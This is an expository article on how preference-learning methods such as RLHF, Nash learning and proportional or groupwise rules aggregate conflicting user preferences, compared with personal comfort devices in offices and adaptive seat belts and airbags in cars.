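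The guarantee on average utility follows from the symmetry of the game. Both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage, and the Nash model must win at least half its comparisons on average against any other permitted model. That includes the model with the highest average utility. If people then choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, a model can't hold its own against the best one unless it also has a fair amount of utility. Gölz and colleagues make this exact by enclosing the logistic curve between two straight lines, which gives

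0 ≤ ¼ × (Nash model's utility) − ((σ(β) − ½)/β) × (best model's utility)

Nash learning's distortion, or worst-case loss ratio, never exceeds the lowest level any method can guarantee when each person supplies one comparison. That level is close to β/2 unless β is small. Unlike RLHF, Nash learning keeps this guarantee for any choice of compared pairs, any starting model and any limit on how far the new model can move from the starting one.

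The guarantee also prevents one kind of minority rule. In the earlier example, RLHF chose *b*, the favourite of 3 per cent of users, because annotators had mostly compared it with a third answer. Nash learning would choose *a*, because it uses direct comparisons between *a* and *b*, and 71 per cent of those would favour *a*.

Despite its better worst case, Nash learning can give a worse result than RLHF. In the earlier case, where 80 per cent of users slightly preferred A to B and 20 per cent had no use for A, noisy voting at a β of 5 led RLHF to the compromise B. Nash learning would choose A, which narrowly beats B and easily beats C, although A's average utility is 0.8 and B's is 0.9. When one answer beats every other, Nash learning gives only that answer unless something keeps it close to the starting model, so a 51 per cent majority can determine every response. The method also needs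 a model that predicts the winner between any two answers, which is harder than giving each answer one score.

### Answers in proportion to their support

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't show those shares directly, but they set upper limits on them. In the cycle, only 25 per cent of people prefer C to B, so at most 25 per cent can rank C first. The same reasoning gives limits of 40 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B. The method finds each answer's lowest vote share against any other answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to that share. Here the limits add up to 100 per cent, so the model gives A, B and C 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the time, matching people's first choices.

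The match is often looser. In the 80/20 example, the limits without noise are 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent each for B and C. Scaling them to add up to 100 gives A 67 per cent and B and C 17 per cent each, although nobody ranks B first. The minority's average utility rises from 0 to 0.32, and the average over everyone falls from 0.8 to 0.72. Always giving B would be better both for the minority and on average, but this rule depends only on first choices.

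Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A film chosen by RLHF won 78 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, and Nash learning did almost as well, but both gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. Under the proportional rule, every film had at least 49 per cent of the probability that its number of supporters would justify. However, the films this rule chose won only 60 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for a random pick. Developers can adjust a parameter to move between proportionality and picking a majority winner, but no rule can fully guarantee both.

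The benefit was less clear with language models. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the proportional version gave every colour at least 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimisation (DPO), but its win rate against the original model fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the guaranteed share rose from 38 to 50 per cent for writing style but only from 13 to 14 per cent for level of expertise. Training is about as demanding as RLHF and more demanding than DPO.

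Proportional output also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. It may therefore work better for story ideas, where everyone benefits from variety, than for advice someone asks for once.

### A set of reward functions that disagree as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the cycle, three functions, one for each ranking, would achieve this with weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The method needs no information about who cast which vote, and its functions may not correspond to real groups, since many different populations could produce the same votes.

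No efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP. An approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the average squared error developers accept. In Halpern and colleagues' method, developers build the set one function at a time. They fit each new function to the difference between the actual vote shares and those the existing set predicts, then readjust all the weights.

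On four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat any single reward function that simply declares a winner, and the improvement tapered off at around six. Such a function is easy to beat. If 63 per cent of people prefer an answer, declaring it the winner gives an error of 37 percentage points, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict the 63 per cent. Using several functions helps later, because ordinary training turns that modest lead into near-uniform output. Halpern and colleagues instead train a separate language model on each function, so strictly speaking users share a collection of models. The service can pick one at random for each request, in proportion to the functions' weights, or show the user several answers.

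Each extra function means another round of training and another language model to run. The method also needs several judgements of the same pair of answers, which many preference datasets lack.

Halpern and colleagues offer a way to remove outliers, which are functions that disagree with the population so often that they might endorse something most people would reject. But the test measures only disagreement. Suppose the same 90 per cent of people disagree with the same 10 per cent on every comparison. The majority's function then disagrees with a random person 10 per cent of the time, and the minority's does so 90 per cent of the time. A developer who removed any function with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would delete the minority's view. That might be right for a view that endorses cruelty, but a preference for religious comfort could fail the same test.

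### Strategic voting

Once people know how their votes count, some may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle, RLHF chooses B. Suppose a quarter of the people who rank A first, or 10 per cent of everyone, pretend to prefer C to B. B's average share of wins falls from 55 to 50 per cent, C's rises to 47.5, and A wins with 52.5. Misreporting is risky, because if more than half of A's supporters do it, C, their last choice, wins.

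The same lie backfires under the other two rules. Nash learning would give A 37.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the proportional rule 36 per cent instead of 40. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on what any group can achieve under the proportional rule. If a group's true share is *w* and the honest votes put its favourite's limit at *u*, misreporting can't raise the favourite's probability above

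*u* / (*u* + 1 − *w*)

For A's supporters this is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40 per cent, which they already have. The bound is looser when the votes give less information about first choices. In the film data, a group that voted strategically raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under a nearly proportional version of the rule.

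Under max-min, people can gain from a different kind of lie, pretending to be worse off than they are. In the diagnosis example, the largest group gets C, which is worth 6 to its members. If they rejected B and C so consistently that their reward model scored B at 3 and C at 1, max-min would switch to B, which is really worth 7 to them. A few coordinated accounts might also form their own group, and under max-min their small number wouldn't reduce their influence.

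Paid annotators have little reason to do any of this, and they usually can't see how others vote. The danger is greater when developers train on ratings from the public, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in 2025.

### What an annotator's vote is for

Which rule for counting votes is fair depends partly on why the developers are consulting annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

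If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgement, disagreement among them is mostly error and majority voting is reasonable. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" when they trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and they screened out many applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Max-min would achieve little with such a pool, because the screening would already have removed many of the people max-min is meant to protect.

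Majority voting also suits evidence about facts. If eleven annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time. When developers want evidence about public opinion, they need to know how opinion splits. Pairwise calibration suits that purpose well, but a majority label discards the split. In its 2022 work, Anthropic mostly treated annotators as a source of evidence. It let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, though its researchers also discussed hard cases with them, which mixed in the researchers' own views.

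The case for max-min or proportional rules is strongest if annotators have authority. Majority rule is the usual way to settle disputes, and people who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. A user who is in the minority on tone, length and values may lose nearly every time. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions.

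A company could also claim public authority for a model while choosing, instructing and overruling the annotators itself, making the public seem responsible for harm. The paper recommends separating the questions and designing a vote for each. For example, a developer might ask doctors whether a medical answer is correct and ask a representative sample how blunt it should be.

### Use by large developers

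The tests of these methods used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several relied on simulated annotators, so they can't show how the methods would perform in a leading chatbot. The company accounts discussed in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* date from 2022 or earlier, before researchers had published most of these methods, so they don't show what the companies do now. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues still described several high-profile systems as trained only on majority labels.

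Some developers have also moved part of the decision away from annotators. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using written principles, so nobody votes on individual answers. The designers normally choose the principles, but in a collective version a representative outside group chooses them. Its members can disagree about principles as much as annotators disagree about answers, so someone still has to choose a rule for counting their votes.

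## Personal control of temperature and car restraints

Every voting rule must choose one model, or one set of models, for all users to share. Physical products can avoid part of this problem if some of the product varies from person to person. A desk fan or heated chair lets an office worker change their own temperature without changing a colleague's, and a car can adjust its belts and airbags to whoever is in the seat.

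### How many degrees a personal device can offset

A personal comfort system is a device that warms or cools one person. *A review of the corrective power of personal comfort systems* (Zhang, Arens and Zhai, 2015) compares these devices by how many degrees warmer or cooler a room can be with the device and still feel the same as it does without it. If people feel neutral at 28 °C with a fan and at 25.5 °C without one, the fan offsets 2.5 degrees.

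| Device | Conditions | Degrees offset |
|---|---|---|
| Fan or air jet aimed at the face and chest | Room at 26–28 °C, gentle air | 1–3, cooling |
| Fan or air jet aimed at the face and chest | Room at 30 °C, stronger air | 2–4, cooling |
| Ceiling fan or large fan | Air at 1 metre per second | 4–7, cooling |
| Cooled chair | Various | 2–5, cooling |
| Heated chair | Various | 7–10, heating |
| Foot, leg or hand warmer | Laboratory | 6–10, heating |
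| Foot, leg or hand warmer | One field study | 2, heating |

These devices need little energy because they act on the parts of the body that cause most of the discomfort. In a warm room people mainly notice a hot head, and in a cool one they notice cold hands and feet. Ordinary space heaters work less well because the warm air they blow also evaporates moisture from the skin. Above about 32 °C, fans can't keep people comfortable unless something cools the air first.

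The last two rows call for caution because the only field result is far below the laboratory ones. *Localized thermal control for global impact*, a newer meta-analysis of 64 studies by Arachchi Appuhamilage, Rijal and Shahzad, gives a lower average, with devices shifting the comfortable temperature by 2.2 °C. The researchers calculated this from people's votes with and without a device at the same room temperature, assuming that one point on the seven-point scale equals about 3 °C. They cite estimates from 2 to 6 °C per point, which would put the average shift between about 1.5 and 4.4 °C. Even the low end is several times the 0.4 °C gap between men's and women's preferred temperatures in the climate chambers.

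### Field trials and energy use

McGowan's *Personal Comfort Systems Study Collects Data to Better Predict Occupant Thermal Comfort* describes a field study in which 40 people used battery-powered office chairs with fans and heating strips in the seat and back. At the end, they reported 96 per cent thermal acceptability and 99 per cent satisfaction with the chairs. ASHRAE's target for a building is 80 per cent, and most buildings miss it. The group was small, though, and people who agree to try a new chair may be more likely than their colleagues to like it. Zhang and colleagues knew of only one published field study in which every office worker was satisfied, and each workstation in that study also had a personal device.

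Personal devices can also save energy if building managers let rooms get warmer in summer and cooler in winter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each degree of change saves about 10 per cent of heating and cooling energy. Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues cite work in which raising the cooling setpoint by 2 °C and lowering the heating setpoint by 2.5 °C saved 25 to 40 per cent. The devices themselves used an average of 43 watts for each degree they offset, so offsetting 2 degrees for one person takes about as much power as an incandescent light bulb.

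If the thermostat setting stays the same, this saving disappears and the chairs only add to the electricity bill. Tenants usually pay for the devices while landlords keep the savings, which Zhang and colleagues give as a major reason so few devices were on the market in 2015.

Using the devices to save energy can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Suppose an employer hands out heated chairs and then lowers the winter setpoint from 22 to 19 °C. Anyone whose battery is flat, who is visiting from another office or who never learned to use the controls now sits in a room 3 °C colder without the extra heat. Nearly everyone now needs a device that was meant as an extra for people far from the target.

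### Finding people who run hot or cold

An employer who can't afford a chair for everyone has to work out who would benefit. On 31 August 2026, ASHRAE approved an addendum to Standard 55 with a survey question on "thermal disposition", meaning whether people usually feel colder or hotter than others. Researchers already used such questions, but their wording varied, which made the results hard to compare. ASHRAE says the answers could help identify people who would benefit from a personal comfort system, or suggest where they should sit.

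Having people switch desks may be the cheapest remedy. According to officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, a study of heated and cooled chairs found that temperatures varied quite widely even among desks in the same thermal zone, so a person who runs cold could swap places with one who runs hot.

The question is in an informative appendix, so it is not a requirement. A building can comply with the standard even if nobody asks the question, and an employer who does ask has no duty to act on the answers.

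### Learning one person's comfort

A personal comfort model predicts how one individual will feel, rather than the group average that PMV predicts. *Personal comfort models* (Kim, Schiavon and Brager, 2018) proposed a general framework for building them. The person reports from time to time whether they would like to be warmer, cooler or neither. Sensors record conditions at that moment, such as air temperature and humidity, and sometimes a wearable device records skin temperature. An algorithm learns which conditions go with which answers and updates the model as more answers come in.

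A model has to predict something before it has heard much from its user, and the population average is a sensible place to start. Suppose each vote gives a rough reading of the temperature someone wants. A standard way to combine the two is

estimate = (*n* × person's own average + *m* × population average) / (*n* + *m*)

where *n* is the number of votes so far and *m* is the variance of one person's readings divided by the variance between people. If readings from the same person vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and people differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 °C, *m* is 2.25. For someone whose readings average 25 °C in a population that averages 22.6 °C, the estimate is 23.3 °C after one vote and 24.5 °C after nine.

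Nine votes are much less likely to be enough when the model also has to learn how the person responds to humidity, clothing and time of day. Rare answers are harder to learn because there are few examples of them. In the smartwatch study by Hirsch and colleagues, each person could give up to 196 answers, so someone who wanted to be warmer a tenth of the time would have given that answer at most about 20 times.

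Few people will answer surveys for that long, so in a second paper, *Personal comfort models*, Kim, Zhou and Schiavon (2018) tried to learn people's preferences from how they used their chairs. They tested six machine-learning algorithms on data from 38 people in one office building, including when each person turned on the chair's heating or cooling. The personal models had a median accuracy of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 for PMV and the adaptive model. Use of the chair's controls strongly predicted what a person wanted.

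This is a clear improvement on PMV, at least in one building among people who had the chairs. But a model that learns from behaviour can't distinguish someone who is cold and never touches the controls from someone who is comfortable.

### Five people in one room

Even if perfect models showed that five people in an office want 20.5, 21.5, 22, 22.5 and 25.5 °C, someone would still have to choose a temperature.

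| Rule | Temperature | People within 1 °C of their wish | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy as many people as possible to within 1 °C | 21.5 °C | 4 | 4.0 °C |
| Median | 22.0 °C | 3 | 3.5 °C |
| Mean | 22.4 °C | 3 | 3.1 °C |
| Midpoint, or max-min | 23.0 °C | 2 | 2.5 °C |

The models supply the five preferred temperatures, but somebody still has to choose the rule for combining them. Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues note that control systems based on personal comfort models face particular difficulties in shared spaces, including inferring preferences realistically and building them into the control logic. If the building's software picks the rule automatically, the staff may not know that anyone made a choice. A person who knows the rule can also gain by exaggerating, as with votes on chatbot answers. Under the mean, the colleague who wants 25.5 °C could claim to want 30 °C and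 raise the temperature by 0.9 °C.

Personal devices reduce the conflict more directly. If each person has a device that can warm them by *h* degrees and cool them by *c* degrees, one room temperature can suit everybody whenever

highest wish − lowest wish ≤ *h* + *c*

The preferred temperatures here are 5 degrees apart. With chairs that warm by 7 degrees and cool by 2, the low ends of the laboratory ranges, any room temperature from 18.5 to 22.5 °C would work, and the employer could choose whichever uses the least energy. But with a foot warmer that offsets 2 degrees, as in the field study, and a small fan that offsets 1, the devices cover only 3 of the 5 degrees, so the office needs a rule for dividing the remaining 2.

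### Belts and airbags that adjust to the occupant

Nobody can adjust belt force by feel during a crash, so the car has to do it. Before the crash, the car estimates who is in the seat using sensors that may include a weight sensor, a seat-position sensor, a buckle switch and interior cameras. When the crash begins, other sensors estimate its severity. The car then sets how hard the belt holds and how forcefully the airbag inflates.

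Most modern seat belts already have two devices that control force. A pretensioner pulls in the slack at the start of a crash, usually by firing a small explosive charge. A load limiter lets out more webbing once the force on the belt reaches a set level, for example using a metal bar that twists inside the retractor. In the simplest designs, that level is the same for everyone. An adaptive load limiter can switch between levels, and an adaptive airbag can vary how much gas it receives or how quickly it lets gas out.

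Volvo Cars has gone further with a belt for its electric EX60 that increases the number of load-limiting profiles from three to eleven. The company says the belt takes account of the person's height, weight, body shape and seating position, and the direction and speed of the crash. It applies more force to a large person in a severe crash, to keep their head from hitting something, and less to a small person in a mild crash, to protect their ribs. Auto Express' *New Volvo Multi-adaptive Safety Belt launched with world-first personalisation tech* reports that Volvo planned a software update to make the number of settings "infinite".

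The reasoning is sound, but Volvo's announcement gives no figures for injuries prevented. It will take years to gather enough crash records for one new model to produce them.

### Evidence from real crashes

The best evidence on modern belts covers all pretensioners and load limiters, adaptive or not. *Effectiveness of Pretensioners and Load Limiters for Enhancing Fatality Reduction* (Kahane, 2013) compared deaths among belted people in US vehicles with both devices and vehicles with neither. In cars, minivans and crossovers, the risk of death was 12.8 per cent lower with both (confidence interval 2.6 to 23 per cent). Truck-based vehicles showed no significant benefit. The devices helped men and women about equally. There were weak signs that older people benefited more and that tall or heavy people benefited less, as one would expect from a belt that gives way at the same force for everyone.

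An earlier study, *Effects of seat belt load limiters on driver fatalities in frontal crashes* (Brumbelow, Baker and Nolan, 2007), found that load limiters alone had not reduced drivers' deaths and might have increased them. In some crashes, a belt that releases webbing lets the head travel far enough to strike the car's interior, so a lower belt force is not automatically safer, even for someone with fragile ribs. The two findings are compatible, since Kahane measured load limiters in combination with pretensioners, which may account for much of the benefit.

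Airbags provide a closer test of adaptation. After early airbags killed children and some small adults, US regulators phased in "advanced" airbags between 2003 and 2006. For children in the front passenger seat, the airbag had to stay off or inflate gently, and most carmakers used sensors to switch it off. In *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags*, Greenwell (2013) found that the risk of death in frontal crashes was 4 per cent lower for drivers and 2 per cent higher for front passengers with the new airbags than with older ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Many of the older airbags already had seat sensors or inflators with more than one level, so Greenwell measured the effect of the new requirements rather than of adaptation itself.

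*How Have Changes in Front Air Bag Designs Affected Frontal Crash Death* (2014) separates the two more clearly. With airbags from before the new requirements, unbelted drivers had a 26 per cent lower death rate if the airbags had advanced features. For belted drivers, the rate was 2 per cent higher, which was not significant. Airbags certified under the new rules showed no overall benefit over the older ones with advanced features, and belted drivers had a significantly higher death rate with them. The paper does not explain this increase. One possibility is that airbags that must also stop an unbelted dummy are harsher than a belted person needs.

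On this evidence, early adaptive features saved lives mainly among people who weren't wearing seat belts. Nobody has yet shown that fitting the restraint force to a belted person's size reduces injuries in real crashes.

### How much simulations promise

Simulations predict much larger benefits. *Improve Safety Balance between Women and Men in Frontal Crashes* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated frontal crashes with ten male and ten female bodies of different sizes and shapes. An adaptive restraint design cut the combined probability of injury by 20 per cent in a 25 mph (40 km/h) crash and by 39 per cent at 35 mph (56 km/h). At the higher speed, the average difference between men and women fell from 24 to 2.8 per cent. The female bodies were reshaped versions of a model of a mid-size man, so they may not capture every difference in how women's bodies respond.

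Part of such a gain may come from replacing a poor fixed design. An earlier set of simulations compared three restraint designs for a sedan and an SUV, each in a 35 mph crash. One was the best fixed design for a mid-size man, another was the best fixed design for the whole population, and the third adapted to each driver.

| Cut in average injury risk, compared with the design for a mid-size man | Sedan | SUV |
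|---|---|---|
| Fixed design for the whole population | 51% | 12% |
| Adaptive design | 59% | 24% |

In the sedan, most of the improvement came from choosing one fixed design with all occupants in mind, which needs no sensors. But that design may have raised the risk for mid-size men, and carmakers whose tests use a mid-size male dummy have little reason to accept that.

A single setting also can't resolve some conflicts. Yang's *Restraint System Optimizations Using Diverse Human Body Models in Frontal Crashes* reports that tall, heavy men tended to push through the airbag and injure their heads, while older people and women were more prone to chest injuries. Changes that helped one part of the body, or one kind of occupant, could harm another.

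All these designs depend on the car correctly identifying who is in the seat. In the earlier belt calculation, the large man needed more force than the small woman could safely take. If an adaptive car classified her as the large man, she would be worse off than with a fixed belt set to suit her and the mid-size man.

### Whether crash tests reward adaptation

Euro NCAP's 2026 tests indirectly reward adaptive restraints. The programme gives points for dummy readings and none for the technology, so a fixed restraint that protected every dummy as well as an adaptive one would earn the same score. Such a restraint would be hard to design because, in the driver's seat alone, the sled tests and simulations range from a small woman at 35 km/h to a large man at 56 km/h, who has more than five times her kinetic energy. A belt that held him just firmly enough would hold her more than five times as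 hard as she needed.

Ellway and colleagues say the low-speed test is meant to encourage adaptive restraints. Developers seem to have noticed, since *Adaptive Restraints for Equitable Protection* (2026) evaluates such systems in simulations based on the new protocols. But the sled tests and simulations together are worth only 10 of the 100 points for crash protection.

The crash tests also don't fully check whether the sensors work. When an adaptive system fails to recognise a dummy as a person, as some do, Euro NCAP allows the laboratory to set the occupant type for the car. This is reasonable, because a camera that is good at recognising people may not recognise a vinyl torso. The result therefore shows how the belt performs when the car has identified the occupant correctly. Euro NCAP assesses occupant monitoring separately, in the safe driving part of its rating.

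The US star rating provides much less incentive. Its frontal test never changes the speed or which dummy sits in which seat, so a carmaker could score well by giving each seat its own fixed restraint setting, without detecting who was sitting there, as long as the car also passed the safety rule's tests.

### Who still gets the default

Personal control helps people only if they have it, know about it and feel free to use it. There are few figures on how often people use heated chairs or desk fans over months of ordinary work, and the evidence on other controls is mixed. The OECD employees had thermostats within reach and undid more than half of the change researchers made to their default setting. However, some students in the residence halls didn't believe they could change theirs.

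Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues add that many people don't know how to operate personal devices, and that social norms favour heating everyone in the same way. The norms may be harder to change, because a new employee can learn to use a heated chair in a minute and still not want to be the only one in the office who needs it. A shared thermostat is worse in this respect because every adjustment also affects other people.

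Cars have a similar adjustable part, the belt's upper anchorage. About four in ten of the very short drivers in the German accident records did not have it at the lowest setting, and the records can't show whether they preferred a higher position or had never tried to move it. An automatic belt avoids this problem because the occupant doesn't have to do anything.

Volvo's new belt leaves out people who can't afford the car. Volvo Cars says the belt covers the two front seats and, for now, will come only in the EX60. Owners of other Volvos can't add it through a software update, and Auto Express expects it to reach each model only when a new generation replaces the old one.

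Earlier belt technology eventually spread to cheaper cars. Mercedes-Benz introduced pretensioners in its S-class in 1981, and by the 2006 model year every new car in the United States had them in the front seats. Load limiters took about 12 years to spread from a Volvo in 1995 to all new cars in 2007. According to Kahane, US regulators never required either device, but they listed the models that had them, and carmakers found that both improved their crash-test results. How soon adaptive belts reach cheaper cars may therefore depend on how many points cars earn in the ratings for protecting people of different sizes, and buyers of used cars will wait longer than buyers of new ones.

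## Language models that adapt to the user

A chatbot writes each answer separately, so it can give a blunt reply to one user and a gentle reply to another who prefers it. Two colleagues in one office, by contrast, share the same air even if each has a heated chair. Users can ask for what they want in an instruction or a setting. Developers can also vary the answers by the groups a user belongs to, or train a personalised reward model, whose scores depend on the individual user's past choices.

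In the earlier example, the majority's favourite answer was A, the minority's was C, and the best shared answer was B, which was worth 0.9 to everyone. A chatbot that correctly identified each user's group could give everyone their favourite, worth 1. But anyone it put in the wrong group would get an answer worth 0, so adapting does better on average than giving everyone B only if the chatbot identifies the right group for more than 90 per cent of users.

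### Settings, memory and stated instructions

OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 and memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, in 2024. In May 2026 it made the default model more personal. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that enhanced personalisation went first to paying users on the web, with free users to follow. Users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can write Custom Rules and choose which apps the agents work with, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

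On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, that a user can override a user-level principle by explicitly asking, and that even an implied preference can override a guideline.

The new edition drops most of the old rules on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. The model still needs a default style for people who have stated no preference, but training now settles more of that style and the public document describes less of it. Mowshowitz also objects that the cuts went beyond style, shrinking what had been whole sections on loving humanity and being curious.

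A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memory and inferred preferences. The model should not use a remembered fact just because it is available, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If users ask how it used their information, it should tell them fully and accurately. These are goals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

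It is unclear how many people change these settings. The closest evidence is Altman's 2025 figures, which showed that few ChatGPT users had been choosing reasoning models. If about as few people use custom instructions, most get whatever the company chose or the model inferred.

### Learning one policy for overlapping groups

An account may reveal a user's age or profession even if the user never opens the settings. Brodkey and colleagues propose using this information in a method they call groupwise learning from human feedback. Developers could run Nash learning separately for each group if nobody belonged to more than one. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to three groups and gets only one answer. Treating every combination as its own group would avoid conflicts between groups, but ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any data.

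Their algorithm works on one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Each group of users has a weight and its own probabilities for the answers. When a user arrives, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the probabilities for that user's groups. It draws one answer from this mixture and a second at random from the remaining answers, and the user picks the better one.

The algorithm then updates every group the user belongs to. Suppose the mixture gave the winning answer a probability of 20 per cent and the losing one 60 per cent. The winner's score is 60/(20 + 60), or 0.75, and the loser's is −20/(20 + 60), or −0.25. Each of the user's groups shifts probability from the loser to the winner in line with these scores. A group that had given each answer a probability of 40 per cent would also gain weight, because its score is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.2, while the mixture's score is always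 zero. At the end, the algorithm averages the policies from all the rounds. Each training user supplies one comparison, while later users supply only their group memberships.

Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every group at once. Within a group, no fixed set of probabilities can beat the learned policy on average by more than

8√(*RH*/*n*) + 8*RH*/*n*

Here *n* is the expected number of training users from the group, *R* is the number of answers minus one, and *H* grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. A group with 1 per cent of users therefore needs about 50 times as many comparisons in total as a group with half the users.

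As the margin shrinks, each group's distortion falls to at most about β/2 for large β, the same limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. This guarantee covers every group, relative to the best outcome that group could have had, while max-min training protects only the worst-off group.

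People who belong to two groups count towards both, which can hide poor service to others. Suppose users fall into three equal sets, with sets one and two in the first group and sets two and three in the second. A policy that served only set two well would give each group half of what it could have had, but the whole population only a third. Developers can guard against this by adding a group that contains everyone.

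### Four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the same coffee ratings they had used for Nash learning, which came from 3,369 participants in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. In each simulated comparison, the person preferred the coffee they had rated higher. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, parents, people who work from home and people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or below. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

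| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Every coffee equally often, no learning | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Under groupwise learning, the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of the utility of its own best fixed mix of coffees, compared with 78 per cent under Nash learning. But handing out the coffees at random gave that group about 89 per cent, so most of the improvement came from no longer following the majority. Averaged over everyone, groupwise learning gave only about 1 per cent more utility than Nash learning.

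The choice of groups also favoured the method. Brodkey and colleagues had explored the data beforehand and included three groups whose preferences ran against the population's. Participants had reported their own age and sex, so the algorithm did not have to infer them.

The guarantee is uninformative for a test this small. At 95 per cent confidence, a group would need about 2,300 members in the training data for the formula to give a margin below 1, the largest margin possible. The group aged 45 or over had about 435. The good result is therefore evidence from one experiment that the method can work with much less data than the theory requires.

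A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and gave a distortion of 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, but its ratings came from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 playing 16 personas. Neither test covers open-ended conversation, where the possible answers can't all be listed in advance. But the coffee test shows that one vote per person can be enough to stop a majority's taste from overriding an identifiable group's, at least when there are four options.

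### What a personalised reward model stores

Two women of the same age who both work from home may still want different answers. A personalised reward model can score answers differently for each woman because it learns from comparisons she has made.

One method is variational preference learning (VPL), from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). A neural network converts several of a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers, with an estimate of each number's uncertainty. The reward model takes the list as an extra input, so the same answer can score differently for two users. Developers can also train the chatbot to use the list, as *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does, instead of adding a description of the user to the prompt.

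Low-rank reward models store even less. They calculate a user's score for an answer as

score = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

where the functions *f* are the same for everyone and the weights *w* belong to the user. Suppose *f*₁ rewards brevity and *f*₂ rewards warmth. One answer scores 2 and −1 on these, and another scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the first answer 1.4 and the second 0.2, so the model predicts that this user will choose the first 77 per cent of the time. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are −0.1 and 0.7, and the prediction falls to 31 per cent. Two numbers per user are enough to reverse the ranking. In practice, training finds the functions, and they may not correspond to any quality with a name.

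*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to the weights. Someone who always picks one style gives the model clearer evidence than someone who picks several, even if both make the same number of choices. The method gives clear evidence more influence and uncertain scores less during training.

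### Accuracy with real users

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the choices of 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The paper's own method learns starting weights that should fit a new user well after a small adjustment, much as a personal comfort model can start from the population average. Each new user supplied about three conversations in PRISM or 50 comparisons of summaries. The table shows how often each method then predicted new users' other choices.

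| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| LoRe, a low-rank model | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Same method, newer underlying model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

With three conversations per person, VPL and LoRe did no better than ignoring who the user was, while Cai and colleagues' new method gained 0.7 points. Part of the larger gain in the last row comes from the newer underlying model. With 50 comparisons, LoRe and the new method each gained about 1 point. Lee and colleagues explain that VPL can collapse when feedback is sparse, so that the stored numbers no longer capture the differences between users. This may be one reason it did poorly.

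The figures for atypical users are harder to interpret. On PRISM, even the best method was right only 37.9 per cent of the time for the tenth of users it predicted worst, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But PRISM has only about 18 comparisons per participant, so each person's test probably covered about nine. If a model were right 65 per cent of the time for every user, chance alone would still bring the average for the worst-scoring tenth down to about 37 per cent over nine comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show that these users have unusual preferences.

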